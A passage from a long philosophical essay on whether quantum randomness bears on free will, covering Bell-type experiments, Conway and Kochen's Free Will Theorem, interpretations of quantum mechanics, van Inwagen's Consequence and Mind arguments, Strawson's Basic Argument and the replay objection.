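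Kavuri and colleagues list what the guarantee assumes: no signal can travel faster than light, the settings are chosen independently of the devices, the measurements of time and distance are accurate, and the recording equipment is secure and records results correctly. They don't have to trust any description of how the photon source works.

In its announcement, NIST goes further and states that scientists have proved Einstein wrong about whether nature is random. It quotes Krister Shalm, a physicist on the project, who defines true randomness as something that "nothing in the universe can predict in advance". His definition is about what can be known in advance, and the experiment does support a claim of that kind.

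Suppose a spy knew beforehand how both players would answer every possible pair of questions. Since the players win more than 75 per cent of the time, there must be rounds in which one player's answer, say Bob's, depends on the other's question. The spy could tell Bob which rounds these are, and Bob could then work out Alice's question from his own answer before light could have brought it to him. So if faster-than-light signals are impossible, nobody can know what the spy knows. Without signalling, the players couldn't win more than 75 per cent of the time if even one of the four answers were fixed. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) proves this for the case where Alice always gives the same answer to question 0.

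This argument doesn't rule out that the answers were determined in advance by facts no one could ever learn. If they were, the beacon's bits would still be just as safe to use in a lottery.

### The Free Will Theorem

Conway and Kochen reached a conclusion that sounds more dramatic than Bell's. Conway and Kochen (2006), in *The Free Will Theorem*, argued that if experimenters have some free will, so do elementary particles. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, based the argument on weaker assumptions. They consider a type of particle for which a measurement called "squared spin", made in any direction, always gives 0 or 1. The theorem has three axioms:

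- *SPIN*: measuring the squared spin in three perpendicular directions gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- *TWIN*: it is possible to prepare two such particles so that if Alice measures hers in three perpendicular directions and Bob measures his in one of the same three, Bob's result matches Alice's for that direction.
- *MIN*: if the two measurements are too far apart for light to pass between them in time, Bob can freely choose any of 33 particular directions and Alice can freely choose any of 40 particular triples, and neither one's result depends on the other's choice.

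Suppose that earlier facts determined both results. By MIN, the result Bob would get depends only on those facts and on his own choice of direction, so the facts assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 33 directions. By TWIN, Alice's three results must agree with this assignment. By SPIN, each of her triples must then contain exactly one 0. But in 1967 Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that such assignments are impossible for certain sets of directions, and Asher Peres later found one such set, the 33 directions used here. So earlier facts did not determine the results.

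Conway and Kochen use "free" to mean only that a result is not a function of anything that happened earlier. Every truly random event is free in that sense, and their theorem, like Bell's, is not about will. It doesn't depend on the experimenters' will either, since Conway and Kochen allow a pseudo-random generator to choose the directions, provided we assume that the particles have no access to the program.

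Cator and Landsman compare the two theorems. Conway and Kochen's has the advantage of using no probabilities, but it has less experimental support, since by 2014 nobody had carried out the paired measurement it describes. Cator and Landsman also find it odd to assume determinism for the particles but not for the experimenters, because the contradiction then looks almost circular. In their own version, a single state of the world determines both the settings and the results. "Freedom" then means only that the settings are independent of the other facts that affect the particles. This is possible in a deterministic world, just as a drug trial can use the digits of π to choose patients even though the digits are unrelated to anyone's health.

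### Can the random numbers be given in advance?

The theorem applies only to deterministic theories, but Conway and Kochen wanted to exclude certain random ones too, including theories of *spontaneous collapse*. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a system's wave function describes several possible results until a measurement "collapses" it to one. In 1986 the physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that collapses happen at random, whether or not anyone measures anything. Conway and Kochen argued that no theory of this kind could fit with relativity. They wrote in 2006 that the random element in such a theory amounts to a sequence of random numbers, and that "it will plainly make no difference to let them be given in advance". The theory would then be deterministic, so their theorem would apply.

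Roderich Tumulka had already built such a theory, in which matter consists of "flashes", the points in space and time where collapses happen. In *Comment on "The Free Will Theorem"* (2006), he replied that the probabilities of the flashes depend on how both experimenters set their magnets. Writing down the flashes in advance would therefore require already knowing the settings.

Conway and Kochen answered in 2008 that one could write down a separate random sequence for every possible combination of settings. With 40 triples for Alice and 33 directions for Bob, that makes 1,320 sequences. Nobody has to know in advance which combination the experimenters will choose, because the flashes follow whichever sequence matches their choice.

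Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, identified the mistake in this answer. The process on Bob's side can select the matching sequence only by using Alice's choice as well as Bob's, which MIN forbids. The CHSH game is a smaller example of the same problem. The players could prepare four sheets of answers, one for each pair of questions. They would write "Alice 0, Bob 1" on the sheet for "1 and 1" and "Alice 0, Bob 0" on the other three. They would win every round if they both used the right sheet, but when Bob's question is 1, he can't tell which sheet that is without knowing Alice's question.

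Goldstein and colleagues also give a random model that satisfies all three axioms. Alice gets 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/3, whichever directions she measures in. If Bob measures in one of Alice's directions, he gets the matching digit of her result. If he measures in any other direction, he gets 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, independently of her result. SPIN and TWIN hold. MIN holds too, if it means that one experimenter's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the other's results. A given digit of Alice's result is 0 a third of the time, so Bob gets 0 with probability 1/3 whatever Alice does. A deterministic model can't satisfy all three axioms, so any way of writing the random numbers in advance must violate at least one of them.

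In 1984, the philosopher Jon Jarrett divided Bell's condition of locality into two parts. *Parameter independence* means that the setting on one side doesn't affect the probabilities on the other. *Outcome independence* means that once we know the complete earlier state and both settings, learning one result doesn't change the probabilities for the other. A deterministic model always satisfies outcome independence, because the state and settings already fix both results. A deterministic model that agrees with quantum mechanics must therefore violate parameter independence. A random model can satisfy parameter independence and violate outcome independence instead.

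Kochen suggested to Tumulka that MIN should apply to the actual result, not just to its probability. Goldstein and colleagues reply that it is unclear what this would mean in a random theory. They seem right, because if a replay with the same settings could give a different result, we can't say what Alice's result would have been had Bob chosen differently.

The random model also weakens Conway and Kochen's claim that the freedom of particles is better than mere randomness. They call the twinned particles "semi-free" because, in their view, the pair makes one joint decision. They think this freedom may explain our own. But a joint toss of ordinary dice, with the right probabilities for each pair of settings, satisfies every axiom of their theorem. Aaronson takes the common view that the merely probabilistic unpredictability of a photon or a radioactive atom has nothing to do with what most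 people call freedom.

Tumulka concedes that if the theory covers every particle in the universe, including those that make up the experimenters, "nature might as well make all the random decisions right at the initial time". The experimenters' choices are then on the tape too, so there are no outside choices to anticipate. He adds that a good theory should still describe how the particles would respond to any setting, whether or not anyone has genuine free will. Otherwise the initial state has to be so contrived that the particles always fit the settings they will meet.

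Quantum experiments don't rule out a tape that only lists everything that happens in the universe. If the tape is supposed to produce the results, then either the part that controls Bob's particle responds to Alice's distant choice, or it was matched to that choice from the start.

### A version without free choice

In *On the Free Will Theorem*, Kochen (2022) tries to do without the assumption that experimenters choose freely. He assumes SPIN, TWIN and a limit on the speed of signals. Suppose someone claims to have a function that predicts Bob's result for each of the 33 directions. Bob has a keypad with 40 keys, one for each triple of directions. As he presses them in order, a screen shows the three predictions for each triple. By the Kochen–Specker result, the predictions for at least one triple must be impossible, such as 1, 1, 1. Bob stops at the first such triple and measures it. The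 measurement gives two 1s and a 0, so the prediction is wrong. Bob makes no choices, and a computer could replace him. Kochen concludes that even an omniscient god would fail this test.

This refutes anyone who claims to have such a function, but a determinist need not claim that. Determinism requires only that the earlier state fixes the results of measurements that are actually made. A god who foresaw which triple Bob would measure could correctly announce that one result. The god fails only because, under Kochen's procedure, it must also predict the results of measurements Bob never makes, and its predictions must be the same whichever measurement he does make. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2020) object to earlier versions on similar grounds in *Systems of random variables and the Free Will Theorem*. They point out that any one pair of particles gives results for only one choice of settings, so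 it isn't clear that a list covering several incompatible choices describes the pair at all.

Conway and Kochen's first paper already contained a version of their theorem that doesn't assume free will. This version, the Free State Theorem, applies to theories that allow any initial state. A deterministic theory that satisfies the axioms can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by ruling out most initial states.

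### Four accounts of the same result

Suppose Alice measures one photon of an entangled pair and gets 1. The leading interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about whether she was always going to get 1.

*Bohmian mechanics* adds exact particle positions to the wave function, which guides the particles and never collapses. Louis de Broglie proposed the idea in 1927 and David Bohm completed it in 1952. The initial positions and the wave function determine every result, so in this theory Alice was always going to get 1. Nobody could have known this, because nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to predict results better than the ordinary quantum probabilities allow. Shalm and colleagues write that hidden variables in one place can change instantly because of distant events. Conway and Kochen conclude that no relativistic version of the theory can exist. Most defenders accept that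 distant events have a preferred order in time, though no experiment could reveal that order.

In *spontaneous collapse* theories, Alice's result was open until a collapse settled it. By Tumulka's figures, a single isolated particle may go about a hundred million years without a flash, but a cubic centimetre of water has about a hundred million flashes every second. A detector contains a huge number of particles, so the result is settled almost immediately once the photon affects it. In Tumulka's relativistic version, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about whether a flash on Alice's side came before one on Bob's, and therefore about which influenced the other. The theory gives only the probabilities of the whole pattern of flashes, and Tumulka thinks there is no further fact about which flash "really" came first. His 2006 version covers only particles that don't interact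 with one another.

According to the *many-worlds* interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function never collapses and there are no extra positions. Alice's measurement leads to one branch of the world in which she gets 1 and another in which she gets 0. The whole branching structure is deterministic, so one successor of Alice was always going to see 1 and another was always going to see 0. Before the measurement, there may be no further fact about which result she will get. Bell's argument doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that each measurement has a single result. Defenders of this view have to explain why Alice should expect one result more than another when both are certain to occur.

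In *superdeterminism*, particles carry prepared answers and nothing travels faster than light, but the settings are not independent of the particles. Dzhafarov and Kujala describe how this could work. Suppose every pair of particles carries an ordinary list of answers, but the source sends one kind of pair when Alice and Bob are going to choose certain settings and another kind when they are going to choose others. The pairs could then win the CHSH game every time, and nothing in the data would reveal the link between pairs and settings. On this view, if Alice got 1, she was always going to get 1, and she was always going to choose the setting she used.

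| Interpretation | Was Alice's 1 determined in advance? | What a replay from the same complete state gives | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes | The same result | Distant settings affect local results |
| Spontaneous collapse | No | Perhaps a different result | Irreducible chance, with links between distant results |
| Many worlds | Yes, and so was the 0 in another branch | The same branches | Every possible result occurs |
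| Superdeterminism | Yes, together with her choice of setting | The same choice and the same result | The past matched the particles to the settings |

Superdeterminism seems the least plausible of the four. Ordinary determinism doesn't imply it, since two things can both be determined without being related to each other. For superdeterminism to explain the 2018 experiment, starlight that had been travelling for years would have had to match photons produced by a laser in the laboratory, trial after trial. The same argument could be used to dismiss the result of any randomised drug trial, because earlier events might have caused the healthier patients to be assigned the drug. Defenders can reply that such matching occurs only in quantum experiments, but they would then need a law that produces it there and nowhere else.

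Experiments may still distinguish between some of the others. Spontaneous collapse theories predict very small departures from standard quantum mechanics, and physicists are looking for them in increasingly large objects. Bohmian mechanics reproduces all the predictions of the standard theory. If those predictions continue to hold, no measurement can show whether the next bit from the Boulder beacon is already determined.

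## What randomness does to the argument that determinism rules out free will

No experiment has shown whether the world is deterministic. Incompatibilists think the answer matters a great deal for free will, and their best-known reason is the Consequence Argument. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thought of it in 1965, after a fellow student told him that most philosophers believed free will and determinism were compatible. He recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that he had great trouble publishing it because referees thought they already knew its conclusion was false.

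### The Consequence Argument

If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before they were born. Nobody has any choice about the laws or the distant past. So nobody has any choice about what follows from them, including their own actions.

"No choice" has a strong meaning here. Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, calls a fact *untouchable* if no human being could ever have done anything about it, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. The fact that there were once dinosaurs is untouchable, but the fact that a safe is locked is not, because someone might guess the combination.

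The argument also needs the rule that if p is untouchable, and "if p, then q" is untouchable, then q is untouchable too. For example, nobody can do anything about the fact that the last dinosaur died long before van Inwagen was born, or about the fact that if it did, he has never seen a living dinosaur. So nobody can do anything about the fact that he has never seen one.

Vihvelin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the formal version from van Inwagen's 1983 book. H describes the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, L states all the laws, and P is any truth about what somebody does. Here □ means "it is logically necessary that" (in the arguments about branching time it meant "it is now necessary that"). N*p* means "p, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Rule Alpha lets us infer N*p* from □*p*. Rule Beta, the transfer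 rule, lets us infer N*q* from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*).

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H ∧ L) → P) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Step 1, rearranged |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Step 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NH | Nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Steps 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | NP | Steps 5 and 6, and Beta |

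The argument avoids the mistake Ockham noticed, confusing a necessary conditional with a necessary outcome, because it includes the further premise that nobody has a choice about H or L.

### Compatibilist replies

An old reply is that being able to do something means that you would do it if you chose to. On this view, van Inwagen was able to stop writing his book and dance, because he would have danced if he had chosen to, whereas a prisoner in a locked cell would still be inside if she chose to leave. People can have this ability even if determinism is true, and it explains why threatening thieves with prison makes sense but threatening people for obeying gravity doesn't. If this is what ability means, Beta fails, because people could have acted differently by choosing to, even though nobody could have changed the past or the laws that way.

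But someone terrified of spiders might pick one up if she chose to, yet be unable to choose to. According to Vihvelin, even compatibilists have rejected the simplest versions of this analysis, though some defend more careful ones.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a different problem with Beta in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, or about the fact that it didn't land tails, because nobody could have made sure of either result. But somebody did have a choice about whether both facts were true, because tossing the coin would have made one of them false. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q", so one of the rules must be wrong. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that Beta was invalid.

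He repaired it by changing the meaning of N. "Nobody has a choice about p" now means that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, p *might* be false. Tossing the coin might have made "it doesn't land heads" false, so people did have a choice about that in the new sense, and the counterexample fails. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield instead combined the past and the laws into one premise, N(H ∧ L), and transferred the lack of choice only to what H ∧ L logically entails.

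*Incompatibilism proved* (2020) goes further and derives a version of the transfer rule from a single plausible axiom about what would have happened if things had been different. *How to Make Beta Better* argues that van Inwagen's revised argument is also logically valid. If both papers are right, the remaining question is whether the past and the laws are up to us.

David Lewis had objected to that step of the argument in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and a woman keeps her hand down during a vote, although she was able to raise it. If she had raised it, either the past or the laws of physics would have been different. Lewis replied that she didn't need the power to change the past or break the laws. In his view, the compatibilist can say that she could have raised her hand, and that the laws would have been slightly different if she had, without saying that she could have caused the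 difference.

On Lewis's theory, if she had raised her hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when events would have departed very slightly from the actual laws. Other philosophers keep the laws fixed, so on their account the past would have been different all the way back to the Big Bang. Her raised hand would not have caused the difference on either account.

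Lewis shows that compatibilists needn't believe in miraculous powers, but van Inwagen can still ask whether this is enough for an ability. His example is Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who is going to stay in prison. Any future in which she escapes must break off from the actual past, follow from a different past, or obey different laws. He thinks she obviously can't bring about any such future. Lewis would say that she can, in the harmless sense. They seem to disagree about what "able" means, and nobody has found a premise that would settle the disagreement without assuming the answer.

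### Replacing the laws with random ones

Van Inwagen also imagines a woman called Jane who is deciding whether to tell John that she lied to him. Suppose that the laws are random, that the complete state of the world just before her decision gives her a 0.6 probability of speaking and a 0.4 probability of staying silent, and that she speaks.

Step 1 of the Consequence Argument is now false. The same past and laws allow a history in which she stays silent, so they do not entail that she speaks. The other premises and both rules are as plausible as before, but they no longer imply that she had no choice.

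Ten million years ago, there was some tiny chance, *c*, that Jane would exist and would speak to John on this occasion. The state of the world at that time and the laws still entail the value of *c*. So if we replace P with "the chance was *c*", the argument still works, and it follows that nobody has ever had a choice about that chance. To conclude that nobody had a choice about Jane's speaking, we would also need the premise that nobody had a choice about the conditional "if the chance was *c*, then Jane speaks", which a chance below 1 doesn't establish.

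Jane's chances may change during her life, as the coin counter's did with each toss, and her own earlier decisions may have helped raise her chance of speaking to 0.6. But those decisions had probabilities too, and she can't have influenced the probabilities she faced when she made her first decision.

The failure of this argument doesn't show that Jane had a choice. Nothing determines when a uranium atom decays, and nobody has a choice about that either. Van Inwagen's definition of "untouchable" makes this easy to overlook. By that definition, the fact that someone's lottery number didn't come up is not untouchable, since with better luck it would have. The argument could fail for an action in the same way, merely because luck might have changed the action.

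One can also patch the argument so that it works without determinism. Let R state how certain random events turned out, with enough detail that H, R and L together entail that Jane speaks. If nobody had a choice about H, R or L, then three uses of Beta lead to the conclusion that nobody had a choice about Jane's speaking. The libertarian therefore has to say that somebody did have a choice about R. In a deterministic world, there was no R to have a choice about, only the past and the laws. This is a real gain for the libertarian, though a small one, because critics will reply that nobody controls how a random event turns out. (If the only random event is Jane's decision itself, R and P are the same fact, and the patched argument assumes what it was supposed to prove. The critics then need a separate reason for thinking that she lacked control.)

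### Where the chance has to fall

The patched argument also shows why a random event in a distant star doesn't help libertarians. Nothing from the star can reach Jane before she decides, so if everything else is deterministic, the state of the world a century ago still entails that she speaks. The Consequence Argument can therefore apply to an act even if some events are random. It requires only one earlier state that nobody had a choice about and that, together with the laws, entails the act.

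A random event can occur much closer to the act and still not affect the argument. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, imagines that it was truly random whether her parents ever met, so nothing before then determined that she would exist. But if everything since then has been deterministic, we can take H to be the state of the world just before her birth, and the argument applies to everything she has ever done.

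In another of Mackie's examples, Alan decides at 10 a.m. to buy a book, and until then there was a real chance that he would die first. Nothing earlier guaranteed his decision, but the only alternative was death, and dying would hardly have been an exercise of free will. A typical libertarian therefore requires that the agent could have *done* something else, given the same laws and exactly the same past up to the moment of decision. Putting off the decision might be enough.

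Van Inwagen came to a stricter view. He argues that if the reasons for one action clearly outweigh the reasons for another, a person isn't able to do the other. On this view, someone who answers a ringing telephone without thinking could not have let it ring. At best, people act freely only when they deliberate and find no obvious answer, which is rare. Van Inwagen thinks they can still be responsible for much of what they do at other times. A politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may be responsible for the results if he formed the habit through free choices in his youth. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett thanked van Inwagen for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism".

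### Epicurus's swerve

Epicurus made the first known attempt to find room for freedom by adding chance to physics, in the form of atoms that swerve. The fullest account is by Lucretius, who put Epicurean physics into Latin verse in the first century BC. He argues that if atoms never swerved, every movement would follow from an older one in a fixed order, and living creatures could not have the will that lets them go where pleasure leads. As evidence, he says that racehorses don't burst out the moment the starting gates open, because the movement has to begin in the mind and spread through the body.

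The horses show at most that some movements begin inside the animal, because a deterministic horse would be just as slow to leave the gate. But the swerve in ancient atomism has the same effect as random laws in step 1 of the Consequence Argument. In both cases, the past and the laws no longer entail what happens next.

In a letter quoted in the Information Philosopher's *Marcus Tullius Cicero*, Epicurus separates what happens by necessity, by chance and "through our own agency", and says that praise and blame belong only to our own actions. So he doesn't seem to have thought that a random event was itself a free act.

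Cicero says in *On Fate* (*De Fato*) that Epicurus proposed that atoms swerve because he was afraid that if weight alone moved them, the mind, whose movements depend on theirs, would have no freedom. Cicero objects that the Epicureans couldn't name a cause for the swerve, and asks whether the atoms draw lots to decide which will swerve. This objection is weaker now, because on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing causes an atom to decay at one moment instead of another, and physicists use the theory anyway.

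Cicero also reports a better criticism from Carneades, who argued that the Epicureans could have defended voluntary movements of the mind without any swerve. He held that when we say someone wills something without a cause, we mean without an *external, earlier* cause. On his view, a voluntary movement is by nature in our power, and that nature is its cause. Carneades seems right that a swerve doesn't make a movement voluntary, but he just asserts that some movements are in our power, which is what determinism had put in doubt.

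### Free will without chance, or in spite of it

Modern libertarians agree that free will requires more than indeterminism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, they disagree about what else it requires and where in the decision process the indeterminism must occur. Van Inwagen admits that he has no idea how an undetermined decision can be up to the person who makes it. He still believes that some are, because he finds this less mysterious than giving up either free will or the transfer rule.

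Most philosophers disagree with van Inwagen. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 59.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 13.7 per cent libertarianism and 12.3 per cent the view that there is no free will. He cautions that philosophers no longer use these terms consistently. Many who call themselves compatibilists mean only that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, not that it leaves anyone able to do otherwise.

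Compatibilists think that free will doesn't need chance. Most of them are confident that people act freely, but don't claim to know that determinism is true. As Mackie points out, they must therefore believe that free will can exist whether determinism is true or false. She thinks even convinced determinists should accept this, because it would be absurd if one random event at the bottom of the ocean took away everyone's freedom.

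Jane's case is harder for compatibilists because the chance lies in the decision itself. If they say that such chance would make her unfree, they can't be confident that people act freely, since many decisions may involve it. Mackie suggests that they say instead that Jane acts freely *in spite of* the chance, just as Alan does in spite of the risk of sudden death. Jane has good reasons for either choice, and nobody is coercing or manipulating her. Compatibilists who say this have to give up the traditional argument that chance in a decision always destroys freedom. That seems acceptable, and they can still ask libertarians why anyone should need the chance to be free.

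The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that control depends on determinism. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people are part of physics, so "me" and "physics" don't compete to settle the future. When physics determines what people do, it does so through their weighing of options, their temptations and their changes of mind. He calls his position "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and control require at least patches of determinism, since nobody could plan or act amid "utter chaos". In *Timeless Control*, he adds that even if the state of the world at 6.30 one morning determined the whole future, it can still be true that the water wouldn't have spilled if he hadn't dropped a glass at 7.00.

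This is a good answer to people who think that determinism makes their choices pointless, much like Chrysippus's answer to the Idle Argument. It doesn't answer van Inwagen, who accepts that choices have effects and asks whether anyone could have chosen differently. The case for Requiredism also overlooks the possibilities between determinism and chaos. If a surgeon's hand does what she intends 999 times in 1,000, and the one failure is truly random, she still has a great deal of control over the scalpel. She needs laws that make her movements reliable, and laws that involve some randomness can do that.

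### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be truly responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. By "true" responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven could be a just response to what someone did. People can believe they have such responsibility without believing in heaven or hell. His Basic Argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

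1. When people act for a reason, what they do is a function of how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in certain respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way.
4. But they could make such a choice only if they already had preferences, values or ideals to guide it.
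5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must be truly responsible for those preferences, values or ideals, and so must have chosen them too, guided by still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson doesn't deny that people can change themselves. Cicero tells of the philosopher Stilpo, who was by nature fond of drink and women but mastered himself so well through study that nobody saw him drunk. Strawson would ask where Stilpo got his wish to reform and his capacity for study. If they came from heredity and upbringing, he wasn't ultimately responsible for them. If they came partly from random events, he wasn't responsible for those events either, and Strawson calls it "absurd" to suppose that such events could help make someone ultimately responsible.

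Randomness causes a problem for the first step. A function gives one result for each state, so if Jane's state of mind left it open whether she would speak, what she did was not a function of how she was. Strawson could repair the step by adding a random number as an input, as with the random tape. Her act would then be a function of her state of mind and the random number, and she is ultimately responsible for neither. But the argument now depends on the principle that someone who isn't responsible for any of the inputs can't be responsible for the result. This principle closely resembles the transfer rule in the Consequence Argument, and philosophers who doubt that rule have reason to doubt the principle too.

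In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman (2018) attacks the claim that people must have created themselves to be responsible. He draws on the debate about *moral luck*, which concerns whether things outside people's control can affect how much praise or blame they deserve. He argues that common sense supports the self-creation requirement in some cases and contradicts it in others. For example, many people blame a murderer less when they hear about his brutal childhood, but people also blame a cruel man for his cruelty without asking whether he chose his character. If ordinary beliefs about responsibility conflict in this way, Strawson can't rely on them to show that the requirement is obvious.

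This reply works well for everyday praise and blame, which may never have required self-creation. It works less well for the responsibility Strawson defines, because it is hard to see how eternal torment could be a just punishment for acts that come from a character the person didn't make. The punishment would be no more just if chance had produced that character.

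## The objection that a random choice is only luck

When Jane told John about her lie, the probability that she would speak was 0.6, so the Consequence Argument can't show that she had no choice. But many critics of libertarianism think she had no choice because her decision was left to chance. They argue that if nothing about Jane or her past settled what she would do, her decision was just luck, like a coin toss.

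This objection is half of an old dilemma, according to which Jane was not free whether or not earlier events determined her decision. If they did, she could not have decided differently, and if they didn't, her decision was an accident.

David Hume argued in 1739 that causes necessitate their effects, so a decision that nothing necessitates has no cause, and liberty in this sense is "the very same thing with chance". In 1934 the American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, compared an undetermined act of will to a man's legs suddenly carrying him off where he didn't want to go. A. J. Ayer argued in an essay in his 1954 collection that if a person's choice is an accident, nobody can reasonably hold them responsible for it, and if it isn't, it has a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that there is no third possibility, because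 he counted as "pure chance" anything that even a superhuman calculator with complete knowledge of the past couldn't predict.

None of the four concluded that praise and blame are pointless. Hume, Hobart and Ayer were compatibilists, who thought a determined act could be free if it came from the person's own wishes. They therefore rejected the first half of the dilemma, but used the second half against libertarians. Smart dismissed the libertarian idea of freedom as confused but kept praise and blame as ways of influencing conduct. Some older compatibilists seem to have held that free will requires determinism. Mackie suggests they may have meant only that free actions need determining causes, not that the whole world must be deterministic.

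Hume's and Hobart's version fails because a memory or a wish might cause a decision without making it certain, as radiation can cause a tumour. Ayer's version has a similar gap, because a choice can have a causal explanation, and so be no accident, without being determined. Later defenders of the objection therefore allow that people's reasons cause their undetermined acts, and ask whether people control which act their reasons cause.

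### The Mind argument

Van Inwagen called one family of these arguments "the *Mind* argument", because so many examples had appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind*, including Hobart's and Smart's. His own example is a thief who is about to rob a church's poor box. The thief remembers promising his dying mother that he would live a good life, and he goes away. Let D say that he had the desires and beliefs that led him to refrain, and let P say that he refrained. D caused P, but it might not have done. With N for "nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether", as before, the argument is:

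1. ND
2. N(D → P)
3. So NP. (From 1 and 2, by the transfer rule, Beta.)

The first premise is that the thief had no choice about his desires and beliefs at that moment. (If he had shaped them by earlier decisions, the argument applies to those decisions instead.) The second is that nobody had a choice about whether those desires and beliefs would lead him to refrain. Speaks (2006), in *Van Inwagen’s incompatibilism*, connects this with van Inwagen's thought that nobody can make an undetermined event go one way rather than the other.

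The conclusion is awkward for van Inwagen because he used the rule Beta in the Consequence Argument, and the same rule now seems to exclude free will whether or not determinism is true. He kept Beta and rejected the second premise.

Finch and Warfield's narrower rule, which covers only what the fixed facts logically entail, lets incompatibilists keep the Consequence Argument and reject the *Mind* argument. The *Mind* argument fails under this rule because the thief's desires and beliefs don't entail that he refrains.

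The second premise also comes very close to assuming the conclusion. If D is true whatever the thief does, then "if D, then P" is true when he refrains and false when he steals. So saying that he had no choice about this conditional amounts to saying that he had no choice about refraining. The corresponding premise in the Consequence Argument has independent support, because its conditional is logically necessary. Here the only support is that the act was undetermined, and whether that takes away the thief's choice is the question the argument was meant to settle.

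Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, looks for independent support in physics. Nobody controls whether an atom decayed in remote space billions of years ago, or the exact position of an electron on Earth today. The same laws apply inside the skull, so nobody controls whether a particular calcium channel opens at the end of a nerve cell. Moore adds that people who don't control a cause don't control its effect, a principle he calls the transitivity of no control and compares to Beta. If random events of this kind cause Jane's decision, she doesn't control it. Moore defines luck as whatever is beyond a person's control, so her decision is a matter of luck.

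This argument seems to rule out control in a deterministic brain too, because people can't adjust their own calcium channels there either and the transitivity principle would apply in the same way. An incompatibilist may welcome that result, but a compatibilist can't use the principle against libertarians without undermining their own view. The argument also treats the events in Jane's brain as something that happens to her before she decides. If some of them are parts of her making up her mind, she doesn't need to control them from outside to control her decision.

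### Rewinding Alice's decision

Van Inwagen later gave an argument that doesn't use Beta, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Babakhanian (2024) quotes it at length in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*. In the argument, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth, though her choice was undetermined. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute earlier and lets events go forward again. He does this a thousand times while we watch.

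After a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After a thousand, the totals are 493 and 508. (Each pair adds up to one more than the number of replays, so van Inwagen seems to be counting the original run.) The proportion of truthful runs settles at about half. Van Inwagen thinks we would become convinced that the result of the next replay will be a matter of chance. But the original run began from the same state as all the others, so its result was a matter of chance too. If our welfare had depended on Alice's honesty, we could only have called ourselves fortunate. He asks how we can then say that she was able to tell the truth and able to lie.

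If a deterministic twin of Alice told the truth once, she would tell it in all 1,000 replays. An agent with a 0.7 chance of telling the truth would tell it about 700 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5. In 95 per cent of series of 1,000 replays, the total would be between about 671 and 729.

| Agent | Truthful replays out of 1,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
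| Deterministic twin | 1,000 | 0 |
| Agent with a 0.7 chance of telling the truth | about 700 | about 15 |
| Van Inwagen's Alice, with a 0.5 chance | about 500 | about 16 |

The replays make the chance easier to picture, but we learn nothing about Alice from them that we couldn't have learned from the probability of 0.5. If she can be in control of a choice with that probability, a thousand replays don't show that she isn't.

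It is also unclear what record a free agent should produce. Pruss (2022) lists three possibilities: the proportion of one choice settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every choice is the same, or the proportion never settles. The first looks like a coin's record, the second like a machine's, and the third like an erratic person's. If none of these looks like free choice, a series of replays may be the wrong way to judge freedom. Whether Alice controlled her decision depends on how she came to make it on a single occasion.

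### Must a free act have a definite chance?

Most critics of the replay argument accept that Alice's choice has a definite probability and deny that this makes her unfree. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, attacks an earlier step. She divides the argument into three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then as God adds more replays, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle on some number.
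2. If it would settle on a number, then her lying had a definite objective probability beforehand.
3. An act with a definite objective probability beforehand is not free.

Van Inwagen supports the first premise with the law of large numbers. According to this law, if an event has the same probability in each of many independent trials, the proportion of trials in which it occurs will probably be close to that probability. But the law applies only to events that have a probability, so we can't use it to show that the proportion will settle unless we assume that Alice's lying has one.

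Buchak gives a sequence that never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on:

| Replays so far | Lies so far | Proportion of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% |
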